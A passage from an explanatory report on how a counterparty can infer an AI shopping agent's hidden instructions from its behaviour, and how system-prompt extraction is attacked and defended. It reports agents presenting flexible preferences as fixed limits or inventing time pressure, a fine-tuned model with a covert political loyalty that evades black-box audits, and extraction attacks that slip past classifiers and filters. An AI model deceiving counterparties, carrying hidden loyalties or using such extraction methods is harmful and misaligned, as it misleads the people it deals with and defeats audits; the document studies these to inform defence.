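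Robinson and Burden also trained a classifier to predict the choices from the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options. This comes close to measuring how much context improves predictions for someone who already knows the model.

| Model | AUC, model only | AUC with the four features | Accuracy with the four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.83 | 74% |
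| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.79 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.78 | 70% |

The gain in accuracy is smaller than one would expect from the AUC, especially for GPT-4o. A forecaster who always predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate would have been right 59% of the time. When Robinson and Burden gave the classifier a numerical summary of each story's full text, the AUC for Llama rose to 0.89, so the four features had captured most, but not all, of what was predictable.

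The result shows that prompt text can affect a choice more than a switch of model, even when the text leaves the incentives unchanged. However, the text was a story rather than a hidden instruction, and in a real negotiation both sides would often know the setting. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to framing.

### Predicting choices from other choices

A seller that has watched the buyer's agent make several choices could use them to predict the next one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well this works when the prompt stays almost the same. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all four.

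For each model, the researchers fitted a formula to its choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is option A's advantage on one attribute, and each β is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. On 100 new problems, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that weighted every attribute equally was 11% less accurate, so the models had distinct priorities that an observer could learn.

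The models were worse at reporting those priorities. The attribute they named as most important matched the formula's main driver only 61.0% of the time. When they instead scored each attribute separately in a fresh conversation, the result was about the same (61.3%). Their answers weren't random, though. When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

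Many of the mismatches were close calls, in which two attributes had almost equal influence. Mismatches occurred in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the two attributes, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. Freedman and Toni examined 314 mismatches in which they could remove either attribute. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice in 59% of them, while removing the one named by the model changed it in 36%. The formula was therefore usually the better guide to what the model would do, although it was sometimes wrong.

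If the seller asks the buyer's agent whether price or sound quality matters more, the answer is useful evidence but may be wrong. A record of which offers the agent has preferred would be better evidence, but few counterparties will have 400 examples.

The researchers gave the models each problem in four layouts and sampled three answers to each. Any two of these twelve answers agreed 73% of the time on average. If a model picks its favoured option with probability q, two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.73 when q is about 0.84. Someone who knew each model's favourite but not the effects of layout and sampling could therefore expect to be right at most about 84% of the time. The formula's accuracy was already close to this limit.

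*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. The model judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. It answered 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about what to do.

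The researchers treated the model as if it had one degree of belief, z, about each case. They inferred z from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others through a simple formula for each yes-or-no decision:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of z

For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a generalised form of AUC. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula in two areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the strongest models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a capable model what it believes may therefore work better than asking it why it made a choice, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

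Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models followed instructions about when to act. They worded one rule three ways: act if the probability is above one-third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that pays two to one. A model that follows the rule should start saying yes at the same level of confidence under each wording. GPT-5.6 Terra came close, and the wording made little difference to the strongest models. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to follow the equivalent rule.

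Knowing an agent's instructions therefore probably helps a forecaster more when the agent is strong than when it is weak. If the consumer's rule is to buy whenever the price is probably the best available today, a strong agent will tend to apply it as written, while a weak one may apply a different rule depending on the wording. But Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, not negotiations, and their predictor could see many answers about the same case. A counterparty would normally have to get those answers from a copy of the agent.

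### What only the fully informed forecaster sees

A copy may reason differently from the agent even with the same prompt. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. They could also predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning.

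The seller could run its copy many times and learn that agents with this prompt accept $185 in 70% of cases. It still wouldn't know whether this agent's reasoning had led it towards accepting or refusing. Reading that reasoning would help, but counterparties don't normally see it.

The consumer may also send the agent private messages during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations, with and without a user on a private channel, across seven games and eight models. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. The preferences were the same in both conditions, but the agent had to ask for them when a user was present and otherwise had them in its prompt.

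Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, and 35.8% more in a simple game of buying and selling one item. They also made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. A seller that had learned how quickly an agent usually concedes without a user would therefore misread its moves when it had one. For example, it might take the slower concessions as a sign of a lower limit.

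The agents' statements also became less reliable when a user was involved. The agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations with a user, compared with 3% of those without. One user described a figure as a strong target, not a hard minimum, and the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable. If a buyer's agent says it can't go above $180, the seller has less reason to believe it when the user may be in contact with the agent.

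The effect came partly from what users said and partly from their presence. When the user sent only a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared. But agents still misled the other side in 3.7% of cases, by misrepresenting the negotiation, inventing time pressure or bringing in terms outside the deal, compared with 2.6% with no user and 5.5% with an active one.

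The size of these effects varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19.0% more with a user, while the 1.7% gain for Claude Sonnet 5 could have been due to chance. Knowing the model therefore helps predict how much an unseen user might change the agent's behaviour. But the users were simulated, and real consumers may pay less attention or give vaguer answers.

What an agent reads while it works can also change its choice. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models play a game in which they chose among baskets of prizes and spent points to see what was inside. The study tested nudges, which change how the options are presented without removing any of them. One nudge offered a particular basket as the default.

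People chose that basket 51% of the time without the nudge and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it 100% of the time with the nudge. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 62% to 99%. When the suggestion came after the choice, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it only 13% and 15% of the time, compared with 34% for people.

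All of these models are now old. Smolin and Wilder didn't test defaults or suggestions, but their results suggest that the strongest current models may be steadier. Cherep and colleagues' findings still show why a small private detail can matter. An agent that always takes the default is very easy to predict for someone who knows which option is the default, but its choice could look arbitrary to anyone else. The headphone seller knows how its own page presents the options, but not how a rival's page does.

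None of these experiments separately varied an agent's tool results or its memory of earlier conversations, so they can't show how much knowing these would improve a forecast. In a purchase, they could easily matter more than the instructions. A $200 limit is almost irrelevant if a tool returns a rival price of $170, and the agent's memory might include a record that the consumer returned the same headphones last month.

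A real seller may also know less than the forecaster given the instructions, because extracted prompts are often incomplete. If the seller has recovered the spending limit but not a line telling the agent to compare three shops, its copy of the agent will accept offers that the real agent would turn down.

### When the agent no longer runs on the public model

Running a copy of an agent to predict its behaviour only works if both use the same model. If the agent is fine-tuned, the seller's copy gives P(action | public model, instructions), while the agent acts according to P(action | fine-tuned model, instructions). Having the exact system prompt doesn't remove this difference.

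Suppose a buyer's agent has been fine-tuned by its owner to hold its offers longer. A seller using the public copy of the model would mistake the effect of this training for a low limit. An unsuspecting seller makes the same mistake when a buyer with a high limit imitates one with a low limit.

The seller might notice such a mismatch if its forecasts kept failing, but fine-tuning can also leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to covertly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. In other conversations, they behaved like normal assistants.

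The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met its conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't meet them, and in at most 1% where the views favoured a different politician.

On ordinary requests, the fine-tuned models barely differed from the originals. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.0043 per token. At that rate, someone with both versions could add up the log-likelihood ratios and reach a total of 3 after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text. But a counterparty has only the public version, so it can't make this comparison.

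Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their outputs. They tried five techniques, including direct questions, and collected 30 answers from each model for every technique and level of knowledge. The table shows detection rates for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
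| The kind of user that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the trigger | 0–17% |

An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also failed to distinguish them from the originals at the first three levels. When the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the hidden behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so a positive result wasn't clear evidence of tampering.

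These are small, older models, and Lamerton and Roger designed the loyalty to be narrow. Most companies that fine-tune a shopping agent want to change its ordinary behaviour, which an observer has a better chance of noticing. An agent that haggles normally but favours a partner's brand under rare conditions would be harder to detect. A seller could find that its public copy closely matches the agent on hundreds of ordinary messages and still mispredict the one important decision.

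Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of the training conversations for how concerning they were, and could pick out the ones that taught the loyalty even when these made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell. An agent's developer could run this check, but a counterparty doesn't have the data.

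## Defences and what they cost

The consumer buying headphones wants an agent that uses the $200 limit without revealing it to the seller. Whoever deploys the agent can add protective text to the prompt, screen incoming messages, check replies before they go out, or store the prompt in a form nobody can read. Researchers have tested all of these defences against prompt extraction, and some work well. They have tested them much less against an observer who infers the limit from the agent's behaviour.

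### Ordering the model not to disclose

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model to reveal the prompt. It can be used with any model and adds a few tokens, but studies disagree about how much it helps.

Zheng and colleagues, who built the extraction system JustAsk, tested two defensive instructions on prompts they had installed in four leading models. A generic order not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer warning, which described the known kinds of extraction attempt and how to respond to them, lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587, with the largest drop on GPT-5.2.

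Li and colleagues reported that a short prohibition greatly weakened all six attacks they ran on GPT-4o chatbots. Their figures support this for the stronger attacks, but two attacks that had recovered very little without the defence scored slightly higher with it.

| Attack | Keywords recovered, without and with the order | Sentence similarity (out of 100), without and with |
|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 49.9% → 14.6% | 81.4 → 72.6 |
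| RememberTheStart | 24.9% → 14.8% | 62.5 → 47.4 |
| T-GPS | 19.8% → 12.8% | 63.7 → 63.7 |
| Direct request | 13.4% → 2.7% | 54.1 → 49.4 |
| PRSA | 5.4% → 7.4% | 58.4 → 61.0 |
| output2prompt | 1.1% → 1.8% | 42.4 → 43.2 |
| Average | 19.1% → 9.0% | 60.4 → 56.2 |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Averaged over the six attacks, similarity to the true prompt fell by 7%, close to the 6% Zheng and colleagues found for a simple order, but the share of keywords recovered fell by 53%. As in Zheng and colleagues' tests on agents, an extraction can lose the important parts and still resemble the true prompt.

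A percentage cut in similarity can also make a defence look weaker than it is, because similarity doesn't drop to zero when nothing leaks. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) measured this floor by running extraction attempts on Llama 3.1 8B without any system prompt. The replies scored 73.2 out of 100 for similarity to the missing prompts, compared with 91.0 when the model had them, so removing the prompt cut similarity by only about 20%. Jiang and colleagues used a different embedding model from Zheng and colleagues, so their floor doesn't apply directly to the JustAsk test. Without a floor for that test, nobody can tell whether a cut of 18.4% is a small improvement or most of what was possible.

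The attackers differed too. JustAsk adapts its approach to each model. Li and colleagues did not design their attacks to get past defences, and they counted an attempt as a failure as soon as the service detected and refused it. GPT-4o is also much older than the four models in the JustAsk test. ExtraHerO's score without the defence was well above the 31% it averaged over all 150 prompts, so the defence test probably used easier prompts. Li and colleagues did not try the prohibition on their phone, web and PC agents.

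An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found that defensive instructions worked against extraction requests they had written by hand. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, gave their attacker 193 requests and let it keep the most promising reply. On two Llama models, at least 95% of the prompts for every task leaked despite an instruction not to disclose them. An instruction that stopped 98% of requests would still let about four of the 193 through.

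### Searching for better protective text

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, used a language model to search for more effective wording, which they add to the end of the prompt and call a shield. The search tries to minimise

leakage + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − utility)

Leakage is roughly the largest share of the prompt's tokens that any of 50 test attacks recovers in the right order. Utility measures how well the agent still does its job by comparing its answers to ordinary questions with reference answers from GPT-4o. A value of 1 means the shield made no difference. The second term heavily penalises any shield that lowers utility below 0.9.

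The optimiser writes five shields per round and receives the scores of the ten best so far before the next round. Measuring leakage alone takes about 2,500 test conversations over ten rounds. After the search, the shield's only overhead is its extra tokens.

Jawad and Brunel tested the method on 60 prompts in three small OpenAI models, using attacks that the search had not used. Another language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the prompt. Depending on the model, prompts and attacks, the attacks succeeded on average 14–78% of the time with no defence, 0–51% with a plain instruction not to disclose the prompt, and 0–13% with a shield. A decoy prompt, which gives the model a false set of instructions to reveal, sometimes increased leakage. Average utility with a shield was at least 99.7% of the original.

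These rates are averages over prompts and attacks. A rate of 8% could mean that a few prompts leak to almost every attack, or that every prompt leaks to a few attacks. The second case would be much worse for a deployer facing a persistent attacker. Jawad and Brunel also didn't test attacks that develop over several turns.

Their judge counted a leak only if the reply preserved the full meaning of the prompt. A reply that disclosed only the headphone buyer's $200 limit would have counted as safe. The search has the same weakness, because a price makes up a tiny share of a prompt's tokens. A deployer who wants to protect one number would need to measure whether that number leaks.

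### Watching the whole conversation

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a defence that looks for patterns across a session because an extraction attempt can consist of many messages that each look harmless. AdvGuard screens messages before they reach the agent and doesn't need access to the system prompt, the replies or the model's internals.

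AdvGuard first uses a small classifier to estimate the risk of each message and blocks any that score above 0.8. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Rewordings of the same question form a growing cluster, while unrelated questions mostly stay separate. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity. A graph neural network, which learns from patterns of connections, then checks whether the cluster looks like extraction. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

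Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on extraction attempts mixed with about nine times as many ordinary messages. It caught 91–100% of the attempts and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary messages. It took 33 milliseconds on average to process each message.

Even a small false-alarm rate could be expensive in a negotiation, because a buyer's agent that cuts off an honest seller loses the deal. If each message independently had a 3.4% chance of setting off a false alarm, 29% of ten-message negotiations would have at least one. The real share may well be lower, because false alarms probably cluster in the same sessions.

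The seller would also probably finish the headphone sale before AdvGuard's main analysis began, since a cluster needs 30 messages. Until then, only the single-message classifier runs. It caught at least 95% of attempts in one group of tests but only 69% in another, where the researchers mixed the attempts into ordinary multi-turn conversations.

Screening each message separately with a classifier does little to stop an attacker who has many requests to try. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that an attacker with enough resources could get past such classifiers. Zhuang and colleagues tested this using only requests that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had judged harmless, and still recovered at least 95% of the prompts for every task on the two Llama models.

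AdvGuard does not cover attempts split across several accounts, or instructions that reach the agent through a document or a tool. It is also unlikely to stop a seller who only names prices and notes the answers.

### Checking replies before they go out

A common output filter stops straightforward copying by blocking any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. In Jawad and Brunel's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the success of one set of attacks from 59% to 3%. When the attackers made the same requests but asked for the answer in another language, the filter reduced success only to 48%.

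The filter can also block correct answers. When Zhuang and colleagues tested it on prompts with worked arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 5% of its previous level, presumably because good solutions repeat phrases from the examples.

Blocking a reply can itself reveal information. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They used a guard that returned nothing whenever a reply seemed to leak the prompt. The guard let wrong guesses about the limit through but blocked guesses close to 100, which revealed the number. A filter that blocked only replies mentioning the headphone buyer's true limit would have the same flaw.

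PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, replaces a revealing reply instead of withholding it. It takes m, the average log probability of the reply's tokens, and calculates

Λ = f_with(m) / f_without(m)

Here f_with and f_without describe how common each value of m is among replies written with and without the system prompt. The deployer uses their likelihood ratio to check what a reply would give away, just as an observer uses this kind of ratio to score candidate instructions. If the reply looks too dependent on the prompt, the model writes another from a dummy prompt of the same length that contains only general instructions.

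Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. On Llama, it reduced the similarity of the true prompt to the model's replies to extraction attempts from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as when the model had no prompt.

The defence needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide in enough detail. It also has to recompute f_with and f_without whenever the prompt changes, and an agent's prompt may change with every tool result. With a strict test, the defence replaces some replies that should have followed the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues relaxed the test, replies followed the prompt more closely, but secrecy fell slightly.

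Regenerated replies could be dangerous in a negotiation. The dummy prompt wouldn't contain the $200 limit, so the new reply might accept $230. A deployer would have to check every offer separately before sending it.

### Prompts that nobody can read

Some defences try to make the prompt useless to an attacker who obtains it. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) starts with a random prompt and adjusts it until the model answers a set of sample questions much as it did with the original. The paper tests this with ordinary tokens and with adjustable vectors, like the soft prompts in SALVE, and reports strong protection for the vectors. A soft prompt has no exact equivalent in words, so the model can't simply repeat it.

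An attacker who could only send queries recovered nothing meaningful from these prompts. Pape and colleagues also tried two attacks with full access to the model and the vectors. One of them recovered individual words but no coherent text.

ProxyPrompt uses vectors too, but adds a second goal. Zhuang and colleagues minimise the sum of two losses:

loss(original answers, new answers) + loss(reply to a request for the prompt, decoy text)

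The first term keeps the agent useful, and the second trains the vectors to produce an unrelated decoy when someone asks for the prompt. One plain request is enough for training, so the deployer doesn't need to predict an attacker's wording.

The team tested 264 model-prompt pairs against the 193 extraction requests. They counted a prompt as leaked if the meaning of even one of its sentences was revealed. ProxyPrompt protected 94.7% of the prompts, compared with 42.8% for the five-word filter. A version without the second goal, which resembles Pape and colleagues' method, protected 81.1%. Average performance on the prompts' intended tasks stayed between 93% and 101% of the original.

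All 14 leaks came from prompts for classification tasks, 12 of them for judging the sentiment of a text. The leaks revealed the general purpose of the prompt but no detailed instructions. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may have to preserve this much information for the prompt to work.

ProxyPrompt requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can use it only if the provider offers it as a service. A deployer can add non-sensitive text afterwards without repeating the optimisation, but must optimise new vectors for any new secret instruction. Zhuang and colleagues also warn that someone could use ProxyPrompt's unreadable prompts to hide harmful instructions from auditors.

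Nayan and colleagues compared several of these defences on the open models GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They used two automated attacks that adapt their requests to the model's replies. The table shows how often the attacker's reconstruction contained the whole prompt word for word, as a range across the models and attacks.

| Defence | Whole prompt recovered | What the deployer needs |
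|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | Nothing |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 37–95% | Control of the model's input |
| Filter for leaked text | 9–33% | The prompt and the replies |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1–14% | Access to the model's internals |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | The messages in each session |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | Token probabilities |

PromptKeeper did best, even though AdvGuard's developers ran the test. AdvGuard came close with much less access to the model, which matters to a deployer who uses a closed one. The figures in the table count only exact copies of the full prompt, so they leave out a reconstruction that got the price limit right but little else. Nayan and colleagues also scored how close reconstructions were in meaning to the prompt, out of 1. PromptKeeper (0.01–0.22) and AdvGuard (0.02–0.25) again had similar scores.

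### What hiding the text leaves exposed

An agent's moves reveal nothing about its instruction only if, at every point in the interaction,

P(action | history, instruction) = P(action | history)

If an agent treats the seller in exactly the same way whatever its price limit, the likelihood ratio between any two limits is always 1, so the seller learns nothing about the limit. But the limit then has no effect on the negotiation. Jiang and colleagues make the same argument about system prompts in general. They argue that the only way to guarantee perfect privacy is not to give the model the prompt, and then the prompt can't guide it.

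A deployer can take a middle course between complete secrecy and complete disclosure by restricting how much each move reveals, which information theory measures in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and telling apart six equally likely price limits takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A seller therefore needs at least three such answers to be certain which limit the agent has. An agent that only accepts or refuses will usually reveal its limit more slowly than one that explains every refusal, but it gives up the chance to argue for a lower price.

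Buying agents with different price limits can also pool, meaning they behave identically, but only until a decision depends on the limit. If an obedient agent accepts $185, the seller can rule out any lower limit, however well the deployer has protected the prompt.

Defences that hide only the text do little against an observer who studies behaviour. ProxyPrompt is designed to keep the agent's answers the same. A seller that tests possible limits on its own copy of the model should therefore find nearly the same evidence in the agent's messages as before, without having to read the vectors.

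PromptKeeper checks for any dependence on the prompt, not just copied words. Jiang and colleagues tested it against the inverter output2prompt. Instructing the model not to disclose its prompt protected none of the prompts in this test, which is unsurprising because output2prompt works from answers to ordinary questions.

| Defence | Similarity, Llama | Similarity, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.5 |
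| PromptKeeper | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| No system prompt at all | 83.0 | 83.5 |

On Llama, PromptKeeper removed about three-quarters of the difference between having a prompt and not having one, and on Mistral it removed about three-fifths. It left more exposed in this test than in the one with direct extraction attempts.

In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a description of the consumer gave away more than a secret limit did. A consumer who wants privacy should therefore probably focus less on protecting the prompt's wording and more on leaving out personal details the agent doesn't need.

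### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or as a security control. It also advises them to keep passwords, access keys and similar data out of the prompt, and to enforce permissions with ordinary software outside the model. The other party may persuade a model to ignore a rule, but its messages don't change how a separate program checks an account's permissions.

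For the headphone purchase, the payment system could reject any charge above $200, whatever the agent had agreed to. This would protect the consumer's money even if the seller manipulated the agent, but it would do less to keep the limit secret.

If the consumer left the limit out of the prompt, no extraction method could recover it from there, but the agent wouldn't know when to stop bidding. It might agree to $230, and the failed payment would then suggest to the seller that the limit was lower. Passwords are easier to protect because a tool can log in for the agent without showing it the password, whereas the agent needs to know the price limit to plan its bargaining.

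### What a model may say about its prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that let a model keep its system prompt confidential but not lie about it. The constitution Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 allows the model to decline to share its system prompt. It also says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, which would rule out falsely claiming to have no prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells the company's models to protect confidential instructions without misleading the user.

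A buyer's agent that followed these rules could tell the seller that it won't discuss its instructions. This reveals very little, because the seller already assumes the agent has some. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, however, agents sometimes fell short of such standards by presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit.

Companies have also taken legal action. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a US company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint accused Pathway of using prompt injection to try to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, which OpenEvidence considers a trade secret.

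US trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. A dispute over prompt extraction may therefore depend on whether a court sees it as reverse engineering or as obtaining the text by deception. A company would probably find it harder to object to a seller who worked out the company's price limit from its agent's offers.
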